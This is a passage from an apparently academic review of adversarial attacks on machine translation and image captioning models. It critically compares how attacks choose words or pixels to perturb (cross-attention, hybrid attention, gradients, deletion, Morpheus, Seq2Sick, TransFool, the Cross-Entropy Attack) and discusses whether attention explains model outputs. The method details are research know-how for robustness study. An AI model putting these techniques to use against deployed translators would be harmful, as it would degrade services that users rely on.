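| Google, cross-attention | 36.9 | 15.9 | 83.8 | 99.7 |
| Google, hybrid | 47.2 | 22.7 | 84.0 | 106.7 |
| Baidu, cross-attention | 47.8 | 22.1 | 83.1 | 105.2 |
| Baidu, hybrid | 54.6 | 25.7 | 83.2 | 108.9 |
| Helsinki, cross-attention | 32.5 | 14.2 | 83.3 | 97.5 |
| Helsinki, hybrid | 47.7 | 20.0 | 83.3 | 103.4 |

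The two rankings use the same replacement step and change the same number of words, so the gaps between their results come from which words are selected for replacement. The hybrid ranking lowers BLEU by a further 6.8 to 15.2 points while preserving almost the same amount of the source meaning. This is good evidence that position selection matters when attacking these translators. Cross-attention alone evidently misses many of the words whose replacement would do more damage.

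Of the five baselines, RAND is the right one for testing whether cross-attention is useful, because it picks words at random and then uses the same replacement step. The other four, which include Morpheus, Seq2Sick and BERT-Attack, replace words in their own ways and so can't serve as controls. Ni and colleagues report that the hybrid attack beat all its competitors on every test set, whatever the number of changed words. They also report that cross-attention alone and self-attention alone each did better than the baselines without attention in most cases.

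Changing only one word is the strictest test of a ranking. In a 14-word sentence, a random choice has a 7% chance of picking the top-ranked word. If the attack changes five words, a random choice will include 1.8 of the top five on average. Averaging results over one to five changes therefore makes any ranking look closer to random than it is when only one word changes.

Much of the hybrid's gain from self-attention may come from steering the attack away from function words. *Unmasking Vulnerabilities* (Ni, 2024), a doctoral thesis that includes the attack, breaks down the selected words by part of speech. Pronouns, prepositions, conjunctions and the like made up 17.2% of the words selected using cross-attention, but only 4.8% of those selected using the hybrid. Adjectives rose from 6.2% to 17.4%, while the shares of nouns and verbs changed by less than three points. A control that picked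 nouns, verbs and adjectives at random, in the hybrid's proportions, would show whether the attention weights contribute anything beyond this choice of word types. The control would also be a usable attack that takes very little compute, since it needs a part-of-speech tagger but no attention weights.

Ni infers from the same breakdown that verbs may be the second most vulnerable type of word, after nouns. The shares are not enough to establish this, because they measure how often an attack picked a verb, not how much damage the change did.

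### Damage or faithful translation

By the sums in the table, the hybrid attack succeeds against all three translators, and cross-attention alone succeeds only against Baidu. These sums are averages over a whole test set, and the result depends on the metric. Measured by BLEU, the altered English sentences kept only 36% to 38% of their similarity to the originals. Adding the fall in BLEU on the Chinese side gives 84 for Google, 93 for Baidu and 84 for Helsinki, so under BLEU even the hybrid attack fails against all three.

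BLEU penalizes changes to the English source heavily because each changed word breaks several word sequences. It penalizes the Chinese translations just as heavily because even a faithful translation of the altered sentence no longer matches the reference. The English sentences lost 62% to 64% of their BLEU and the translations lost 47% to 55%, so even a flawless translator might well have shown a similar drop.

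Zhang, Zhang and colleagues proposed round-trip translation in *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation* to avoid such misjudgements. A method for ranking positions can score well by picking the words whose replacements change the reference translation most, probably content words more often than not, even if those replacements don't confuse the model. The USE scores partly guard against this because they give credit for a correct synonym, and by that measure the hybrid still does 3.6 to 6.8 points more damage than cross-attention.

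### What tuning the mixture adds

Ni and colleagues chose $\lambda$ separately for each victim. They tried every value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 on 1,000 sentences held out from the training data and kept the one that lowered the victim's BLEU most. The best values were 0.68 for Google, 0.47 for Baidu and 0.41 for Helsinki.

The search makes the comparison with cross-attention alone somewhat unequal. It includes both pure rankings as endpoints, so the hybrid can't do worse than either on the tuning sentences. That advantage could disappear on new sentences, but with one tuned number and 1,000 sentences the search is unlikely to overfit much, and the gains in the table are large. The comparison with RAND is a more serious problem because RAND has nothing to tune. A ranking that mixed two crude scores, such as word length and rarity, might also improve if the attacker could tune the mixture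 on the victim. Without such a control, some of the hybrid's lead over random selection could be due to feedback from the victim.

Collecting this feedback also takes up to 101,000 queries per victim, because the search tries 101 settings of $\lambda$ on 1,000 sentences. Greedy selection takes about 15 queries for a sentence of average length in the first test set, one for the original and one for each deleted word, so the same number of queries would cover all 6,000 sentences in that set. In practice, many settings of $\lambda$ pick the same words, so an attacker who stores the translations would need far fewer queries for tuning. Tuning also happens only once, whereas greedy selection needs new queries for every sentence. The hybrid attack is therefore better suited to altering a great many sentences than to altering one.

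Ni and colleagues interpret the $\lambda$ value for Google as favoring cross-attention and the values for Baidu and Helsinki as favoring self-attention. Their formula implies the reverse, because $\lambda$ multiplies the self-attention score. Ni repeats the mistake in the thesis.

Even with the direction corrected, the size of $\lambda$ is a poor guide to which score decides the ranking. For example, three words might have cross-attention sums of 2.0, 0.6 and 0.4 and self-attention sums of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. At $\lambda=0.68$, their hybrid scores are 1.25, 0.87 and 0.88. The first word ranks first by a wide margin, as it does under cross-attention alone, even though self-attention has more than two thirds of the weight and ranks that word last. This happens because the self-attention sums are too similar to affect the order much. The Helsinki results are consistent with this, since Helsinki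 has the lowest $\lambda$ of the three but gains the most from adding self-attention.

### What the surrogate's weights can mean

To justify ranking words by cross-attention, Ni and colleagues treat each weight as a conditional probability:

$$a_{ij}=P(\hat h_j\mid w_1,\dots,w_n)=\frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_{m=1}^{n}\exp(e_{mj})}$$

Here $\hat h_j$ is the output word, $w_1$ to $w_n$ are the source words, and $e_{ij}$ is the score that enters the softmax. The right-hand side is the ordinary attention weight. The middle expression is the probability of one output word given the whole source sentence, a single number that can't depend on $i$. If four source words have weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the probability would have to be 0.7 and 0.1 at once. A model can give a word 99% probability while spreading its attention evenly, or put nearly all its attention on one source word while splitting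 the probability among ten translations.

The attack still runs as before, since it only adds up the attention weights. But the error removes the reason to think that the sum measures a word's contribution to the translation. The remaining support for the ranking is the general argument about small changes in an encoder vector, and the results.

The type of surrogate matters too. Its decoder is an LSTM that reads the encoder through a single attention layer, so there are no layers or heads to average, and the weighted mix of encoder states goes almost directly into the prediction of the next word. In Hsieh and colleagues' experiments on classifiers, attention picked out influential words much better in an LSTM than in BERT. The results on Google, Baidu and Helsinki therefore don't show that a transformer's cross-attention would work as well.

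The surrogate can apparently be quite unlike the victim. A small recurrent network trained mostly on short subtitles is a poor imitation of a commercial translator, and it probably translates a long sentence from Wikipedia badly. If its attention weights are still useful, they must reflect something fairly general about the sentence, such as which words carry the content. To get weights that relate to the victim's own translation, an attacker could run the sentence through the victim once, feed the resulting translation into the surrogate's decoder, and read off the weights for those words. This takes one query and avoids ranking words by their links to a translation that the victim would never produce.

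The Helsinki model allows a more direct check. Ni and colleagues treated it as closed, but Helsinki's translation models can be downloaded, so a researcher could run the same attack using the victim's own cross-attention. If the LSTM's weights worked as well as the victim's, using a surrogate would not weaken the attack. If both worked about as well as choosing content words at random, neither set of weights would be much help in choosing which words to attack.

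### Examples built for one translator and sent to another

Ni and colleagues also ran a conventional transfer test. They changed one word per sentence to attack mBART, a multilingual transformer from Facebook, and submitted the same altered sentences to the Google, Baidu and Helsinki translation systems. Sentences altered using the three attention-based rankings did the most damage on all three systems.

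The test is less informative than it looks because the published algorithm, as written, uses the victim model only to choose $\lambda$. An attack that uses cross-attention alone or self-attention alone should therefore produce the same sentence for mBART as for Google, so it does not test transfer. The hybrid attack transfers only the value of $\lambda$ chosen using mBART.

Attacks that tailor each sentence to mBART, by following its gradients or checking its translations, lose the benefit of that tailoring on another model. This puts them at a disadvantage in the comparison with the attention attacks, which aren't tailored to mBART. That independence is useful to an attacker, who can try one altered sentence on any translator. But the result doesn't show that different translators attend to the same words. Showing that would require ranking words by mBART's own cross-attention, then comparing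 that ranking with rankings from the other models or with how their translations change when those words are altered.

### Choosing pixels instead of words

Like a translation model, an image captioning model has an encoder, which turns the image into vectors, and a decoder, which writes a sentence while attending to different parts of the image. *AICAttack* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2024) uses the attention weights to choose which pixels to change. For each word $t$ of the caption, every pixel $p$ has a weight $\alpha_{p,t}$, and the weights for one word sum to 1 over the image.

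They compared two ways of using these maps to choose a region to attack. The sentence-based version, their main method, adds up each pixel's weights over all the words and keeps the pixels with the highest totals. The word-based version keeps the top pixels for each word and joins the resulting regions. The region's size is adjustable in both versions, and they set it to half of the image's pixels.

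The union can grow quickly. If each word of a ten-word caption selected half of the image and the halves were unrelated, together they would cover 99.9% of it. Real attention maps overlap, so the figure must be lower, but the word-based version may still exclude very little. Li and colleagues observe that it includes background regions linked to words such as "a", "in" and "is". Adding the maps together before selecting the region keeps it at half of the image and concentrates it on the main objects.

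The attack then changes 500 pixels within the region, or 1,000 when the victim uses larger images, and shifts each colour value by at most 50. To find good changes it uses differential evolution, a search method that works with a population of candidate solutions. Here a candidate is a set of pixel coordinates and colour changes. The method creates a new candidate from three old ones:

$$x_{new}=x_1+F\,(x_2-x_3)$$

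with $F=0.5$. If the three candidates give a pixel red values of 100, 130 and 110, the new value is $100+0.5\times20=110$. The attacker has the victim caption the new image and keeps the candidate if the caption's BLEU score against the human captions falls. Five rounds of this were about enough, as further rounds brought no steady improvement. Unlike the hybrid attack on translation, the method needs the victim's output for every candidate, so it consults the victim throughout.

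### Attended pixels compared with random ones

Li and colleagues attacked two captioning models. Show, Attend and Tell has a convolutional encoder and an LSTM decoder, and BLIP is a transformer. The images came from COCO and Flickr8k, which have five human captions per image. The control for attention is N-Pixel, an attack that picks its pixels at random. The table shows how far BLEU-2, a version of BLEU based on single words and pairs of words, fell from starting values between 0.457 and 0.504.

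| Pixels to change | Show, Attend and Tell, COCO | Show, Attend and Tell, Flickr8k | BLIP, COCO | BLIP, Flickr8k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.179 | 0.166 | 0.073 | 0.073 |
| Word-based attention | 0.170 | 0.168 | 0.074 | 0.071 |
| Sentence-based attention | 0.188 | 0.175 | 0.104 | 0.081 |

Word-based selection was no better than random overall, as expected if its region covers most of the image. Sentence-based selection came first in all four columns, but on Show, Attend and Tell it beat random pixels by only 0.009. Nearly all of the damage to that model comes from changing 500 pixels and optimising the changes, wherever the pixels are.

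A rough calculation suggests that attacking the attended half of the pixels does only slightly more damage than attacking the other half would. About half of the random pixels fall within the attended region, so if the damage simply adds up, the random attack's 0.179 drop in BLEU-2 is the average of the drops from attacking each half. Attacking the attended half lowers BLEU-2 by 0.188, so attacking only the other half should lower it by about 0.170. For BLIP on COCO, the same calculation gives a larger difference, with drops of 0.104 for the attended half and 0.042 for the other. Damage may not add up this simply. Attacking the least attended half directly would test this, as Hsieh and colleagues did with the least attended word.

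The large gap for BLIP on COCO is the best evidence for using attention, but its size depends on the metric. ROUGE-2, which counts pairs of words, fell by 0.041 with sentence-based attention and by 0.020 with random pixels. BLEU-1, which counts single words, fell by 0.060 with attention and 0.059 with random pixels, and BLEU-4 fell by 0.066 and 0.062. On Flickr8k the gap in BLEU-2 shrinks to 0.008. Each setting had only one run on about 1,000 images, so it is hard to tell whether the COCO result reflects something about BLIP or is mostly chance.

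Li and colleagues also varied the size of the region while keeping the number of changed pixels fixed. The drop in BLEU-2 fluctuated but mostly grew as the region expanded. They conclude that a narrow region can miss important parts of the image. This result fits poorly with the idea that attention ranks pixels by influence, since the narrowest region contains the pixels with the highest scores and should be the most sensitive. One possible explanation is that 500 changes packed into a small area may largely repeat one another. Another is that Show, Attend and Tell attends to a coarse grid of image regions, so neighbouring pixels have nearly the same score and the ranking among them means little.

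The choice of optimiser affected the results more than the choice of pixels. When the attacks used the same attention region on Show, Attend and Tell with COCO images, two gradient methods lowered BLEU-2 by 0.103 and 0.122, particle swarm optimisation (another population-based search) by 0.135, and differential evolution by 0.188. However, differential evolution could shift a colour value by up to 50, compared with 16 for particle swarm and 8 for the simpler gradient method, so part of its lead may come from larger changes.

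### Whose attention guides the pixel attack

Li and colleagues describe the attack as black-box and take the attention weights from a captioning network "such as" Show, Attend and Tell. Li (2025) writes that the attention maps come "from the captioning model" in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Generative Models*, a doctoral thesis with a chapter on the attack. When the victim is also Show, Attend and Tell, the network supplying the attention weights has the same architecture as the victim and may be the same trained network. If it is, the attacker has read the victim's internal values, and only the search for colour changes is black-box.

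BLIP should therefore be the fairer test of using one model's attention to attack another. If the attack on BLIP used maps from Show, Attend and Tell, the results in the table are surprising, because the maps helped more against BLIP than against the model that produced them. Perhaps both models depend on the main objects, and random changes to the background disturb BLIP less. If the maps came from BLIP itself, the experiment doesn't involve a surrogate.

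Li and colleagues also took images they had altered to fool Show, Attend and Tell and gave them to three other captioning models, mPLUG, BLIP-2 and ExpansionNet v2. AICAttack's images lowered BLEU-2 more than those of the competing attacks. The images carried over both the pixel positions and the colour changes already fitted to Show, Attend and Tell, so this test can't separate their effects. To isolate the effect of the positions, an attacker would take the attention region from one model and run a new colour search on another, once with that region and once with a random region of equal size.

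Li and colleagues concluded that retraining Show, Attend and Tell with up to 5,000 attacked images reduced the damage from the attack, but their results may show the opposite. They list the change in BLEU-2 under attack as −31.581 points for the original model and −28.667 after retraining. These figures appear to be the scores that remained after the attack, printed with a minus sign. The main results put the original model's loss at 18.8 points, and subtracting that from its unattacked score of 50.381 gives exactly 31.581. The BLEU-1 figures match in the same way. If so, retraining on the full data left the model slightly more vulnerable.

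Li's later attack on question-answering models combines each word's attention score with a score based on removing the word, instead of relying on attention alone. It then replaces the highest-scoring words with synonyms from BERT.

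## Choosing tokens by gradients, deletion or search instead

An attacker trying to raise the model's loss can also start with the tokens that affect it most. For a translation model, the loss is $L=-\log P(y\mid x)$, where $x$ is the source sentence and $y$ is a reference translation or, if the attacker has none, the model's own translation of the unaltered sentence. The loss is high when the model gives $y$ a low probability.

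### Rankings based on the loss

The simplest version scores token $i$ by $\lVert g_i\rVert_2$, the length of the loss gradient $g_i=\nabla_{e(x_i)}L$ that AdvGen uses to pick replacements. The length shows how sensitive the loss is to the best possible small move, but the attacker may have no replacement word in that direction. A more specific score multiplies the gradient by the proposed change:

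$$s_i(w)=\big(e(w)-e(x_i)\big)\cdot g_i$$

Suppose word A has the gradient (4, 0) and word B has (1, 1). A has the longer gradient, at 4 compared with 1.41. But if A's only acceptable replacement moves its embedding by (0.1, 2) and B's moves it by (1, 0.5), the predicted rise in the loss, which is the dot product of the gradient and the move, is 0.4 for A and 1.5 for B, so B is the better target. Ranking candidates by this dot product selects the position and the replacement together.

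Roth and colleagues note that gradient scores rest on the assumptions that the loss is nearly linear around the original sentence and that the other tokens stay fixed. They suspect that neither assumption usually holds, though gradient-based attacks tend to succeed anyway. Wallace and colleagues, whose attack produced the 22°C error, reduce the risk from these assumptions by using gradients only to shortlist changes, then running the model on each one to measure the actual rise in the loss.

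Deletion needs no gradients. The attacker removes each token in turn and scores it by $L(x_{-i})-L(x)$, where $x_{-i}$ is the sentence without token $i$. Some attacks instead replace the token with a neutral one, such as a marker for unknown words. BERT-Attack, an attack on text classifiers, uses BERT's mask token for this and then generates replacements with a language model. Ranking the tokens takes less computation than finding replacements. Tuck and Verma note that BERT-Attack considers up to 48 substitutes for each piece of a word, which makes 5.3 million combinations for a word in four pieces. They used a version that swaps whole words.

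Deletion scores, like falls in BLEU, can be large even when the model translates the changed sentence correctly. If an attacker deletes "Thursday" from an English sentence, a good French translation should drop "jeudi", which raises the loss against the original reference. The score also doesn't show whether replacing the word with a synonym would cause a mistake.

### Morpheus and the fall in BLEU

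Users of a commercial translator see only translations, not probabilities, but they can still score a word by changing it and measuring how far BLEU falls. *It's Morphin' Time! Combating Linguistic Discrimination with Inflectional Perturbations* (Tan, Joty and colleagues, 2020) presents Morpheus, an attack that works this way but doesn't sort the words afterwards. It goes through the sentence in order, tries the other inflected forms of every noun, verb and adjective, and keeps the form that most raises the loss or most lowers a metric such as BLEU. If the score is still above zero at the end of the sentence, it makes another pass in reverse order.

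In one example, changing "struck" to "strikes" and "Fox News" to "Foxes News" in an English sentence about an Israeli air strike in Syria produced a French translation about Nicolas Sarkozy visiting the Congo.

Morpheus lowered the BLEU score of a large English-to-French transformer from 43.16 to 20.57, while giving every eligible word a random inflection lowered it to 30.41. Both methods go through the same words, so the extra 9.8-point drop comes mainly from choosing more damaging inflections. The choice of words may also contribute a little, because Morpheus can leave a word unchanged if no other form does damage. To rank words by their effect on BLEU, an attacker would change one word at a time in the original sentence, record the largest drop for each, and then sort the words.

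### What the rankings cost

The table gives the cost of ranking an input of $n$ tokens.

| Ranking | Forward passes | Backward passes | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 1 | 0 | Attention weights |
| Gradient length | 1 | 1 | Parameters |
| Gradient times change | 1 | 1 | Parameters |
| Deletion or masking | $n+1$ | 0 | Output probabilities |
| Fall in BLEU after deletion | $n+1$ translations | 0 | Translations |
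| Fall in BLEU, $k$ replacements per token | $kn+1$ translations | 0 | Translations |

The two BLEU rankings are slower than you would expect from their counts, because a transformer can score a known translation in one parallel pass but has to write a new one token by token. For a 20-token sentence with a 20-token translation, deletion takes 21 scoring passes, while the BLEU version takes 21 translations, or about 420 decoder steps. The attention and gradient rankings also need one translation first if there is no reference.

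Ranking tokens by attention is only slightly faster than ranking them by gradients. Tuck and Verma measured the time to rank the words of a text and mask the top 20, and the two versions differed by 0.001 to 0.005 seconds per text. Deletion takes more computation but works without access to the model's internals. Attention is therefore clearly more efficient only when compared with methods that query the victim model repeatedly, and an attacker with a surrogate model can also avoid those queries by using the surrogate's gradients.

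### A benchmark that left attention out

In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) compared ways of ranking words for attacks on text classifiers, keeping the replacements and constraints fixed. They attacked BERT and an LSTM on Yelp and film reviews, and BERT on entailment. Each ranking attack replaced words in ranked order, using the most damaging substitute for each, until the label flipped or no options remained. Substitutes came from neighbouring GloVe word embeddings or from one of two lexical databases, HowNet and WordNet.

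The success rates below are percentages averaged over the five combinations of model and dataset. The last column gives the average number of queries per successful attack on BERT, using Yelp reviews and WordNet substitutes.

| Order of attack | GloVe | HowNet | WordNet | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 29.5 | 72.0 | 60.0 | 118 |
| Gradient length | 31.3 | 73.8 | 60.4 | 94 |
| Deletion | 30.9 | 81.1 | 60.5 | 238 |
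| Unknown token | 31.1 | 81.4 | 61.2 | 232 |
| Unknown token times best replacement | 33.0 | 87.8 | 63.3 | 395 |
| Beam search, no ranking | 35.3 | 90.7 | 68.8 | 9,674 |

Deletion beat random order by 9 points with HowNet, but by only about 1 point with GloVe and half a point with WordNet. The calculation for a single attention head suggested the opposite, that position should matter most when replacements are tightly constrained. One explanation is that when the list of substitutes is short, most texts that survive the attack would survive it whatever order the tokens were attacked in. Even beam search, which tries every replacement at every position and keeps the eight best altered texts at each step, succeeded only 35.3% of the time with GloVe.

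Success rates also understate the value of a good order, as with the attack by Maheshwary and colleagues. Order probably matters mainly because the altered text has to stay similar to the original, so changing unimportant words limits the changes the attack can make later.

The best ranking in all 15 settings multiplied the effect of replacing a word with an unknown token by the effect of the word's best replacement. This fits the point from the gradient example that a word is a good target only if the attacker has something harmful to put in its place. Finding such a replacement takes more queries, and in 8 of the 15 settings this ranking used more than plain greedy search, which tries every option at each step.

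Ordering words by gradient length beat random order in 12 settings, usually by a small margin, and tied in one. On entailment with HowNet, however, it succeeded 68.4% of the time, compared with 82.6% for random order. Zeng and Xiong's gradient sampling also did worse than random on a translation model, so gradients are not always a strong baseline for judging attention. Gradients had an advantage over deletion under tight query limits, because deletion uses one query per word before making its first replacement.

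Yoo and colleagues did not test attention, as Roth and colleagues note in a footnote. Hsieh and colleagues found that greedy selection easily beat attention in BERT, but their attacks changed a single word and allowed almost any replacement, so their results can't show how attention would have done in Yoo and colleagues' tests.

### Searching all positions at once

A ranking can also miss words that matter mainly in combination. Suppose words 1 and 2 give the model the same clue, so changing either one alone raises the loss by 0.1, but changing both raises it by 3. Changing word 3 raises the loss by 0.5 regardless of the other changes. An attacker who follows the ranking and can change two words would pick word 3 and one of the others, raising the loss by 0.6 instead of 3.

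Seq2Sick, introduced by Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018), in *Seq2Sick* (a different group from the one behind AdvGen), avoids ranking by letting every position move at the same time. It adds a vector $\delta_i$ to each word's embedding $x_i$ and minimises

$$A(x+\delta)+\lambda_1\sum_i\lVert\delta_i\rVert_2+\lambda_2\sum_i\min_w\lVert x_i+\delta_i-w\rVert_2$$

where $A$ is high while the attack is failing and $w$ runs over the embeddings of real words. The last term keeps the altered vectors near real words, and after each step the method moves every vector to an actual word. Skipping that projection until the end doesn't work. When Cheng and colleagues optimised freely and looked up the nearest words afterwards, all 100 attempts to force a chosen word into a summary failed.

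The middle term, a group lasso, selects the positions. At each step it shortens every $\delta_i$ by a fixed amount and sets any $\delta_i$ shorter than that amount to zero. If the amount is 0.5, a change of length 2 shrinks to 1.5 and one of length 0.3 becomes zero. A word ends up different only if changing it helps the attack enough to offset this repeated shrinking.

Cheng and colleagues tested Seq2Sick on LSTM models. In summarisation, it changed 2 or 3 words out of 30 to 36 and produced a summary with a different word at every position in 84% to 86% of cases. In translation from English into German, it succeeded 89.4% of the time but changed an average of 3.5 words out of 11.5. These changes often lost the original meaning. For example, "A child is splashing in the water" became "A children is unionists in the water". A correct translation could also meet the success criterion by accident,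 since one extra word at the start would shift all the others out of place. On a transformer, the success rate for forcing one chosen word into the translation was 17% lower.

TransFool, by Sadrizadeh and colleagues, uses a similar method but controls meaning better. Its objective combines damage to the translation, similarity to the original tokens and fluency according to a language model. Each gradient step moves all the tokens, then a projection maps most of them back to the original words and a few to close neighbours. The attack stops when BLEU falls to 40% of its starting value, or after 500 steps.

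Sadrizadeh and colleagues count an attack as successful if BLEU falls by more than half. Against an English-to-French transformer, TransFool succeeded on 69.4% of sentences, kNN (the nearest-neighbour attack by Michel and colleagues) on 36.5%, and an adapted Seq2Sick on 27.0%. kNN, which picks important words first and then replaces them, also changed more tokens than TransFool (19% against 14%), so fewer changes don't explain its lower success rate.

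The search method seems to matter more than the embeddings. When Sadrizadeh and colleagues gave both attacks the language model's embeddings, TransFool succeeded 69.5% of the time and kNN 32.1%. With the translation model's embeddings, the rates were 68.3% and 36.7%. This is fairly good evidence for searching positions jointly, but TransFool also takes far more steps, and it needed 26 seconds per sentence compared with 1.5 for kNN.

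Some of the drop in BLEU counted as damage comes from correct translations of the changed words. In one example, TransFool changed "Oregon" to "Quebec" in a sentence about the most eager participant in a driving experiment. The French translation correctly said "Québec", which lowers BLEU against the original reference, but it also left out the claim about eagerness, which is a real error.

TransFool used a surrogate model to attack mBART50 and succeeded for 70.2% of English-to-French sentences, with 27 queries per sentence to check whether to stop. A word-replacement attack by Zhang and colleagues succeeded for 56.2%, with 1,423 queries. Neither comparison includes an attention-based attack.

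### The argument against word rankings

Ni, Gong and Liu (2025), in *Cross-Entropy Attacks to Language Models via Rare Event Simulation*, argue that attackers should stop ranking words altogether. They say that the ranking measures are ineffective, that many of them need confidence scores which real services don't provide, and that optimising a few preselected words limits what an attack can find. Ni was also the lead author of the hybrid attention attack paper.

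Their alternative, the Cross-Entropy Attack, starts with a list of substitutes for each word, taken from the overlap between a language model's suggestions and HowNet. All the substitutes for a word begin with equal probability. The attack then repeats three steps:

1. Draw 100 altered sentences, choosing a substitute for each word according to the current probabilities.
2. Score each sentence by $\big(1-\mathrm{BLEU}\cdot S_{tgt}\big)\cdot S_{src}$, where $S_{tgt}$ is the new translation's similarity to the reference and $S_{src}$ is the altered source's similarity to the original.
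3. Keep the better half, and set each substitute's probability to its share of the kept sentences.

If one substitute for a word appears in 30 of the 50 kept sentences, another in 15 and a third in 5, their new probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. After up to 50 rounds, the attack takes the most probable option for each word. Harmful combinations can survive because the attack scores whole sentences, although it updates the probabilities for each word separately.

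The table shows how many BLEU points each attack removed from English-to-Chinese translations on two test sets, WMT T1 and T2. The attacked models are T5 models and models that the paper labels mBART. The download links for the mBART models lead to other translation models, including one of Helsinki's.

| Attack | T1, "mBART" | T1, T5 | T2, "mBART" | T2, T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Sick | 7 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
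| Morpheus | 11 | 12 | 12 | 13 |
| Hybrid attention | 14 | 16 | 16 | 17 |
| Cross-Entropy Attack | 17 | 20 | 17 | 16 |

The Cross-Entropy Attack did the most damage in three of the four cases, and the hybrid attention attack did the most in the other. On average, the Cross-Entropy Attack lowered scores by 17.5 points and the hybrid attack by 15.8. The Cross-Entropy Attack also kept slightly more of the source meaning, with similarity scores of 85 to 90, compared with 83 to 86 for the hybrid attack.

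This is a small lead for a method that optimises BLEU directly and can request 5,000 translations per sentence. The hybrid queries the victim only to tune its mixture, so it uses fewer queries in total once an attacker has more than about 20 sentences. Ni and colleagues report that their attack is still faster, taking 4.3 seconds per example compared with 52.4 for the hybrid. However, they list these translation times under an emotion classification dataset. Requesting 5,000 translations in 4.3 seconds would also mean more than 1,100 a second, so either most runs end early or the times measure something else.

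The results don't establish that rankings are ineffective, because the attacks differ in their substitutes as well as in how they choose positions. The paper doesn't test a version that ranks words and then uses the Cross-Entropy Attack's substitutes. Its only test of the search method alone, on a news classifier, compares it with two other searches that don't rank words. If anything, the translation results are encouraging for using attention to choose positions, since an attack that fixes its positions in advance did nearly as well as one that searches at length.

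Ni and colleagues also attacked small versions of Llama and Gemma used as translators, and their method again did more damage than Morpheus and Seq2Sick. The hybrid attack takes its attention weights from other models, so it could have run there too, but they did not test it on these models.

### Finding words that an attacker has changed

Tuck and Verma's tampering detector, Guided Perturbation Sensitivity, is more accurate with gradients than with rollout, and this holds beyond the news classifier described earlier. The figures below are accuracies averaged over two classifiers, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, and three datasets. The word-level attacks are TextFooler, which ranks words by deletion, and BERT-Attack.

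| Ranking | Word-level attacks | Character-level attack |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Attention rollout | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Attention times its gradient | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Gradient length | 0.86 | 0.93 |

Rollout was barely better than random for word-level attacks. For the character-level attack, it beat random on average, but the two averages are equal if one of the six settings is excluded. Multiplying each attention weight by its gradient closed more than half of the gap to the gradient ranking. This is what one would expect if the weights contain some information but don't reflect how the rest of the model uses the information they pass on.

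Detection accuracy measures the quality of a ranking only indirectly. For BERT-Attack and TextFooler, rankings that put the altered words nearer the top tended to give better detection, with rank correlations of 0.66 and 0.52. The correlation for the character-level attack was −0.10, so the accuracies in that column are little evidence of which ranking best identified the altered words.

The share of altered words that appear in each method's top 20 is more direct evidence. For Yelp reviews and RoBERTa, the top 20 words by gradient included over 80% of the altered words when the attacker had changed one to six. The top 20 by attention included less than 40% in the most heavily altered texts. Part of that decline is unavoidable, because 20 words can include at most half of 40 altered ones, but gradients did better on the same texts.

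This is limited evidence about attacks on translation models. The study includes only successful attacks, and a word whose replacement has just flipped the label may well have a large gradient for that reason, whereas an attacker has to choose words from the clean text. The attacks also picked their words by measuring changes in the classifier's output, which favours a ranking based on the same output. Rollout traces self-attention through an encoder, so the study doesn't test cross-attention, which links source words to output words.

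The study is therefore good evidence against using rollout to find tampered words in classifiers, but only weak evidence about using cross-attention in an attack. Attention beat gradients in Zeng and Xiong's attack on a translation model, but they did not test ranking words by gradient length or by deletion. Adding those two rankings to the same attack, with the same replacements and number of changed words, would show whether cross-attention can beat the alternatives an attacker would consider.

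## Does attention explain what a translation model outputs?

An attacker who ranks words by attention assumes that changing a highly attended word will change the output. Researchers have argued since 2019 about the related question of whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Only some of their experiments matter much to an attacker.

### The dispute over explanation

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied models in which a recurrent network reads a text and a single attention layer combines its outputs. They found that attention weights agree only weakly with other measures of importance, and that very different weights can produce the same prediction.

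They ranked the words of each text by attention, by gradient, and by how much the prediction changed when they left the word out. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of words in the same order and 0 if they agree on half of the pairs. For film reviews, τ between attention and leaving words out was about 0.3, which means the two rankings agreed on the order of roughly 65% of word pairs, compared with 50% expected for a random ranking. On a task that separates posts about hockey from posts about baseball, τ was 0.05 for one class and 0.14 for the other. The τ between gradients and leaving words out was higher than the τ between attention and leaving words out by more than 0.2 on average.

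Jain and Wallace kept a trained model fixed and changed only its attention weights to show that different weights can give the same prediction. In one negative film review, the model's own weights emphasised "waste", but other weights that emphasised "was" gave the same prediction. Jain and Wallace argued that a reader can't treat either word as the reason for the prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the existence of a second explanation doesn't make the first one false. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had adjusted the weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. In their own test, they gave a trained LSTM's attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word on its own. On film reviews, the simple network reached an F1 score of 0.905 with the LSTM's weights and 0.863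 with equal weights. With weights from a model trained to make the same predictions while attending differently, it reached only 0.700. The LSTM's weights evidently contained information about which words matter that a model with a different architecture could use. This is mildly encouraging for attacks that choose tokens using a surrogate model's attention.

An attacker needs to predict damage, which doesn't require a unique explanation of the output. Suppose an attention head mixes two words that both have the value 3. The output is 3 whatever the weights are, so weights of 0.9 and 0.1 explain it no better than weights of 0.1 and 0.9. If the first word is then replaced with one that has the value 0 and receives the same weight, the output falls to 0.3 if that weight is 0.9, but only to 2.7 if it is 0.1. The weights predict the damage correctly even though swapping them would not have changed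 the original output.

Attention's weak agreement with other importance measures is a bigger problem for the attacker, and Wiegreffe and Pinter called the experiments that showed it convincing. However, τ covers every word in a text, while an attacker cares only about the top few, and Jain and Wallace concede that the agreement might be strong for those words. The lowest correlations also come from a task that barely needs attention. On the hockey and baseball posts, Wiegreffe and Pinter's LSTM scored 0.942 with learned attention weights and 0.934 with equal ones.

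Jain and Wallace found that τ between attention and gradients on film reviews was 0.37 with a recurrent encoder and about 0.65 with one that processes each word separately. They suspect that the recurrent encoder lowers τ because each of its vectors can contain information from the whole text. A transformer's encoder also mixes information from different words, so the same problem could affect cross-attention, but they did not test translation.

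### Replacing a translation model's attention

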